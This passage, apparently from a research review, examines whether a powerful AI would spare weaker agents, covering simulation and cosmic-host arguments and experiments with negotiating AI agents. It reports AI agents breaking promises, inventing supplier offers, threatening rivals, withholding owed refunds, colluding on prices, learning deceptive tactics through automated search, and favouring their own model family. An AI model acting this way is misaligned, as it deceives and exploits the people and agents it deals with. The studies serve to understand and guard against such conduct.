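If c is one billionth and L is one half, q only needs to be slightly above two in a billion. *Time to think about ASI constitutions* describes an argument of this kind: a superintelligence should preserve life on Earth because doing so would take few of its resources and it can't rule out that it is in a simulation or that aliens are watching it. With numbers like these, almost any doubt would be enough, so the argument depends on whether its premises hold.

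A dominant AI could have a selfish reason to treat weaker agents well if something stronger than it might exist. Bostrom thinks something stronger probably does exist, and uses the term "cosmic host" for whatever beings have the most influence over the universe. They could be advanced civilizations in a very large universe, the people running a simulation that contains ours, or a god. But most of these beings might never be able to reach the AI, and Bostrom accepts that the part of the universe we can observe may contain no other civilization. He also warns that some selfish reasons for good behaviour depend on uncertainty, which could disappear as a civilization learns more. An AI might spare people while it was unsure of its position, then stop once it was confident that nothing could threaten it.

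The stronger beings must also want the AI to treat weaker ones well. Bostrom suggests that they may have developed shared norms, as countries have, and that they might prefer newcomers who are modest and cooperative. But norms made by the powerful need not protect the weak. He considers it possible that the rules give one vote for each unit of energy, or more votes to more powerful civilizations, and neither rule would give humans much of a say. He also thinks that an exclusive focus on human welfare might be objectionable. Some beings might penalise an AI for wasting resources on people. If the AI has probability r of meeting such a being, and would also lose L if it did, the condition becomes (q − r)L > c. A tiny q is then no longer enough, because the AI has to know which of two tiny probabilities is larger.

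Christiano gives a reason to think q is larger. Humans or other evolved species elsewhere may have kept control of their AIs, and many would care about the survivors in places where control was lost. They could simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had taken over, then reward those that spared people. If an AI saw a one in a million chance of being in such a test, and sparing people meant giving up a billionth of everything, a reward worth a thousandth of everything would be enough. Redwood Research adds that only a few of these civilizations would need to offer such rewards, even if most had better uses for their resources. Soares is sceptical of such schemes, though he doesn't rule out that aliens might buy stored copies of human minds.

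The hardest premise to defend is that the AI's treatment of people affects how something stronger treats the AI. In a simulation, the link is simple, because whoever runs it can see what the AI does. For distant beings that will never meet the AI, the argument depends on an unusual theory of rational choice. The computer scientist Gary Drescher defends one in his 2006 book *Good and Real*. He argues that when two agents reason the same way, each should choose as though it were choosing for both, even if neither can affect the other. Two identical programs playing a single prisoner's dilemma should therefore cooperate, because they will make the same choice and both do better if they both cooperate. Drescher uses similar reasoning to support a version of the golden rule. On this view, a strong agent should treat a weak one as it would want a stronger agent to treat it, because the stronger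 agent may be reasoning in the same way.

Many decision theorists reject this argument because the AI's choice causes nothing to happen to the distant being. Even if they are wrong, the argument requires the AI and the distant being to reason alike about this particular choice. A much stronger being might know that nothing stronger than itself exists. It would then have no reason to follow the rule of sparing weaker agents, and the AI would gain nothing by following it. The AI might also adopt a narrower rule, such as sparing only agents that could become as powerful as itself, which would include young AIs but exclude people.

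*What can we say about the cosmic host* concludes that Bostrom's framework needs better support for its assumptions about what superintelligences and aliens would want and how similarly they would think. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence should be better than humans at judging such questions, so people can't tell in advance whether it would find his argument convincing. They also couldn't hold it to the argument if it later changed its mind.

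## How AI agents have treated weaker counterparts in markets

People and companies have begun to let AI bargain for them. An LLM agent is a large language model, such as Claude or GPT, set up to act for a user, for instance by buying goods or negotiating a contract. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents for deals with suppliers, according to GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Some agents bargain much better than others, so researchers can test whether the better ones take more from weaker agents than they would from equals.

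A stronger agent can end up with more because it bargains more skilfully, or because it is willing to lie, threaten or exploit a mistake. Bargaining skill will probably grow as models improve, whatever their developers want, but developers can try to make models less willing to exploit others.

### Unequal agents in one market

In December 2025, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, ran a market in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that 69 employees took part, each with $100 to spend. Claude briefly interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The agents then found partners, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

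Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants didn't know how the versions differed or which version would decide what they took home.

| Measure | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
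|---|---|
| Deals completed | About 2 more per person |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Average fairness rating, where 4 favours neither side | 4.05 instead of 4.06 |

The average price was about $20, so each price gap was roughly an eighth of the average. Two Opus agents are about equally strong, so the $2.45 that a buyer lost by using a Haiku agent is a reasonable estimate of how much the stronger agent took in these deals. The estimate may be too high, because Opus agents may also have been better at spotting good opportunities. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

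An eighth of the price can be a much larger share of what a person gains from trading. Suppose each deal creates $10 of surplus, which equally strong agents would split evenly. Someone whose agent closes six deals on those terms gains $30. With a weaker agent, the same person might close only four deals, each on terms $2.50 worse, and gain $10. Half of the $20 loss comes from worse terms and half from the two missing deals. Only the loss from worse terms is extraction, because nobody captured the value of the missing deals.

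People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice a disadvantage. After seeing their results from all four markets, participants rated each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was almost exactly in the middle for both models. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. That split could easily be chance, though such a small survey could also have missed a moderate preference for Opus.

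Exit, punishment and reputation can protect weaker parties only if someone notices a bad deal. It is hard to tell that a price was $2.45 too high without knowing the lowest price the seller would have accepted.

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports a smaller gap in retail bargaining, where buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than they would have with equally capable agents. An agent's own mistakes could be much more expensive. One buyer hoped to get an iPhone for $500, but the agent overspent by $400, agreeing to pay $900. A 2% loss would have been about $20, since the phone usually sold for about $1,000.

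Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 belong to the same generation of models, so the gap between them was tiny compared with the gap there would be between people and an ASI. A wider gap would probably move prices further. But as long as buyers know what an item is worth to them and can refuse to buy it, a skilful seller can at most take almost all of the surplus from the trade.

### Skill and willingness

Project Deal also gives some evidence about willingness, because some participants told their agents to bargain hard and others asked them to be nice. Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for this, Anthropic estimated the effect at about $1, too small to distinguish from zero. Buyers who told their agents to bargain hard paid 56 cents more than others, which could also be chance.

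Anthropic doubts that the agents were just bad at following instructions. One employee asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so with enthusiasm. This shows that the model could change its style, but it is less convincing evidence that the model would bargain harder against a weaker opponent when told to.

Anthropic ran a second, more controlled market in *Project Swap* (2026). Employees at six offices each brought in a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. According to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, an article on a Swedish business site, 201 employees took part. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half also had to help everyone get a book they liked. The ruthless agents did only 0.02 better on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading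 from Haiku to Opus improved results by about 0.12, six times as much.

Both kinds of agent were limited by how little they knew about their users, since even a ruthless agent can't gain much for its user without knowing what the user wants. Participants ranked ten books, and an agent's ranking agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concludes that this was the main reason the market fell short.

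These two experiments suggest that skill matters more than instructions among recent Claude models. They don't show how much a fully ruthless agent could take, because Anthropic trains all its models to be considerate, and an instruction to be ruthless may only partly override that training.

Models may also leave an advantage unused because they fail to recognise it. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four language models with human negotiators, including in six scenarios where one side had more power. People adapted to their situation, but the models started from one extreme of the range in which a deal was possible and aimed for a fixed result, however much leverage they had. Such a model would offer a desperate seller the same price as a comfortable one. This lack of skill may look like restraint, but better training could remove it.

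The same may or may not be true of the best current models. Researchers at Yale ran 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models to find out which does best and why, but the university's announcement named neither the models nor the winner, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026).

### When the other side can walk away

Ruthlessness can also fail because the other side refuses to deal. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes an international competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations, from simple sales to contracts with many terms. Warm agents consistently did better than cold ones.

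One entry, The Art of the Deal, had instructions to win by ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. GlobeNewswire reports that other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to get much for itself. Another, Therapist 2.0, had instructions to build rapport by listening, then use everything it learned to get as much as it could. It closed deals, did well for itself and left the other side with a good impression.

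Therapist 2.0 was therefore warm but not restrained. Some of its success came from finding terms that helped both sides, but it is unclear how much came at the other side's expense. The other agents' satisfaction doesn't show how much, since people in Project Deal were also satisfied with deals that were worse than a better agent would have gotten them.

How much an agent gains from ruthlessness depends on how easily the other side can refuse. Suppose a ruthless agent and a warm agent each bargain with a separate counterpart over the 60 units of surplus in the running example. The ruthless agent demands 45 and gets it 40% of the time, for an average of 18. The warm agent asks for 35 and gets it 90% of the time, for an average of 31.5. The ruthless agent would do better if its counterpart accepted more than 70% of its demands, which is likely if the counterpart has no one else to trade with.

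In the competition, an agent that walked away lost only that deal. No agent could seize the other side's goods, stop it from leaving or cut off its electricity. The result therefore supports the idea that being able to walk away limits how much the other side can take, but it provides little evidence about an agent that could prevent the other side from leaving.

Warmth itself may also have helped less than it seems, because people wrote their own instructions, and those who chose a warm style may have written better instructions in other ways. The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared for each negotiation by working out its goals, how much each issue mattered and when it should walk away.

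### Searching for an opponent's weaknesses

The right to refuse protects an agent only if it knows when to refuse. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) tested how well six language models protected themselves against an opponent that kept looking for ways to make money from them.

In one game, two agents divide 100 units, but each has a private cost of 30 if they reach a deal. A deal therefore creates a surplus of 40, while an agent that refuses gets 0. One agent, the target, was a language model that never changed. At first, its opponent averaged between 20 and 22 units, about half of the surplus. An automatic search then generated new versions of the opponent's instructions, tried them against the target and kept the most profitable ones, using only the opponent's profit as feedback.

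| Target | Opponent's average gain after the search | Most the target can have gained on average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65 | −25 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | −24 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 58 | −18 |
| GLM-4.6 | 55 | −15 |
| Kimi-K2 | 42 | −2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 39 | 1 |

Five of the six targets did worse than if they had refused every deal. GPT-OSS-120B evidently accepted 5 units to cover costs of 30. GPT-5.2 resisted best, but it played only 20 games and its results varied widely.

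The 60-unit limit in the running example depends on the weaker party being able to tell when a deal is worse than leaving. An opponent that can mislead that party could take more than the whole surplus without using force.

The opponents learned, without being told to cheat, to probe for information, open with offers that distorted the target's expectations and make deceptive commitments, because the search kept strategies that earned more. Rewarding an agent only for profit can thus make it more willing to exploit others as well as better at it.

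Wang and colleagues then added short rules based on the successful attacks to the targets' instructions, and most of those attacks stopped working. This is encouraging for a weaker party that can see how it lost, but an opponent could search for a way around the new rules. A dominant agent could probably search for new attacks much more often than a weaker party could update its defenses. It would be in the same position as the agent that Weis and colleagues trained against a frozen opponent.

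People have found weaknesses in AI agents in a similar way. When Anthropic put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop, mischievous employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. The model was the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the employees had little to gain. Still, the example shows that an agent can know far more than its customers about most things and lose money to them.

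### Broken promises

An agent can also lose by trusting what others say they will do. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced what it would do and then acted. The agents were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6.

When all five agents used the same model, their honesty depended heavily on the game. Claude never broke its word in a game where everyone's reward depended on the least effort anyone made, but it broke its word 62% of the time in a game where someone had to volunteer to bear a cost for the group. Across the games, the rate ranged from 15% to 97% for GPT-5.2 and from 10% to 99% for Llama. Where agents broke their word most often, more than 90% of the breaches followed the agent's private plan. The models wrote these plans themselves, so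 the plans may not reveal what produced the behaviour.

Counting lies is a poor way to measure exploitation, because some broken promises do no harm. One game resembles a dinner where five people split the bill equally, so each is tempted to order something expensive and let the others help pay for it. Everyone gets 3 points if all order cheap meals and 2 if all order expensive ones. Llama agents announced expensive orders and then ordered cheap meals, so they broke their word 98% of the time but earned almost 3 points each. GPT-5.2 agents broke their word about as often, but they ordered expensive meals and earned 2 points each.

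Mixed groups are more relevant to extraction. Some models treated announcements as commitments they could plan around, while others treated them as empty talk. Shi and colleagues found that this difference gave some agents higher payoffs than others from the first round, and the gaps lasted through all ten. An agent could lose because it understood a promise differently from the agents around it, even if it was no less capable.

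The losing agents in mixed groups seem to have kept trusting the others, even though every agent rated the others' trustworthiness after each round. Agents in some single-model groups did change their behaviour. At the dinner, Claude broke its word every time in the first round but only 6% of the time in the second. Ten rounds may have been too few for the mixed groups to adjust, and they are too few to show how years of dealing with a dominant AI would turn out.

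### Rival vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, ran a longer simulation in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 each managed a vending machine on the same street for a virtual year. They could email each other and complain to a management contact that never intervened. Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine* reports that Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 for a drink, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

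Sol had reason to undercut the other sellers, even by one cent. Inc. Russia reports that each drink cost the sellers $1.50. If 90 customers a day buy from the cheapest machine, and divide equally when prices are the same, each seller makes $19.50 a day at $2.15. By charging $2.14 alone, Sol would make $57.60. If the others matched its price the next day, Sol would still make $19.20 a day. At 30 cents less per day, it would take more than four months to lose what it gained on the first day. The cheated sellers could have punished Sol more severely by cutting their prices further, but they would have lost money too.

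Across six runs, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its rivals, while Sol broke two and Kimi one. Opus 5 also invented cheaper offers to get lower prices from suppliers. It began selling stock to competitors at a discount if they charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused. This is closer to how a dominant agent would behave than anything in Project Deal, because Opus 5 tried to make its rivals depend on it and then used that dependence to control them.

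In a version of the test with only one machine, Opus 5 never lied directly to customers, but it deliberately ignored requests for refunds it owed them. It started with $500 and finished with an average of $11,182, a record for the test. Keeping the refunds evidently lost it little or no business.

The models knew they were in a simulation. Inc. Russia notes that the researchers consider the test better for individual observations than for ranking models by trustworthiness. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson still thinks the results matter, because nobody has shown that current models can reliably tell a game from real life. The contrast with Project Deal suggests that a model's willingness to exploit others depends on its task. Anthropic's agents traded among colleagues in a market the company had deliberately kept friendly, whereas the vending agents had to make as much money as possible.

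Customers benefit when sellers undercut each other, but AI sellers sometimes collude instead. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes pricing experiments in which three to eight Claude agents sold the same good at the same cost. Agents that could chat privately agreed on a minimum price by the third round. Agents without private chats used the public order book to match their prices to the penny. Preventing AI sellers from talking secretly would therefore not be enough to protect buyers.

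### Regard for weaker models

An agent that cared about its counterpart might take less than it could. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) looked for regard for other AIs' welfare in five models across seven settings. In one setting, a model supervised another that expressed distress. In another, a model designed experiments on other models and could add protections, such as a way for them to leave. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most regard, followed by Kimi K3.

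This is some evidence for Christiano's view that training may give AIs a slight concern for others. But Opus 4.8 showed less concern when helping meant giving up more, and less for models with fewer parameters, which are usually less capable. If AIs treated people the same way, they would show the least concern when they had the most to gain by taking from people and those people were least able to resist.

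Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also showed more regard for models from their own family. That could help copies of an AI form a coalition that excludes people. Cassel and colleagues warn that regard between AIs could make misaligned agents more likely to cooperate with each other.

Their tests measured behaviour that looked considerate but could have had other causes. A model that is considerate in one setting may also be ruthless in another. Opus 5, from the same family as Opus 4.8, broke more agreements than either of its rivals in the vending simulation. The models and tasks differed, so the contrast doesn't prove that a profit motive overrides concern for others, but it is a reason not to rely on good behaviour outside markets as evidence of good behaviour in them.

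### Rules for negotiating agents

Developers are still working out how an agent should treat the other side. According to Realtid, which cites the Financial Times, Anthropic has asked law firms how lawyers fight for their clients while accepting that the outcome should be reasonable. One idea is for users to sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that sets out what their agent may do. Anthropic has also considered how often an agent should check with its user, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming paranoid. The company declined to comment on the report.

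American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for a client, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. Comparing AI agents with human ones, Anthropic's researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, plus a test of whether they have understood their client. Such rules could have prevented the $900 iPhone, and the book market shows why a test of understanding would be useful.

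But most of these rules protect the agent's own client. A certified agent that always got the best price for its user would take more from a counterpart with a weaker agent. Requiring agents to be honest with the other side would stop invented offers and false commitments, the most obvious abuses in the vending and bargaining experiments. It would do little to narrow the price gaps in Project Deal, which could arise from skill alone.

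Vaccaro points out that AI could narrow or widen these gaps. Good agents could help people who have never been able to afford a professional negotiator, but differences in bargaining power could grow if the strongest agents go mainly to those with the most money. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) also think markets of AI agents could worsen inequality, and they discuss auctions as a way to allocate resources fairly. An auction leaves less room for haggling, but a more capable agent might still bid better.

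A marketplace could address the skill gap more directly by supplying the same model to every user, as Anthropic did in two of its four markets. People could still get worse deals because they had worse alternatives or because their agent misunderstood them. But a marketplace would probably earn more by selling better agents to richer users, and the employees who had Haiku showed little sign of noticing that they had a reason to complain.
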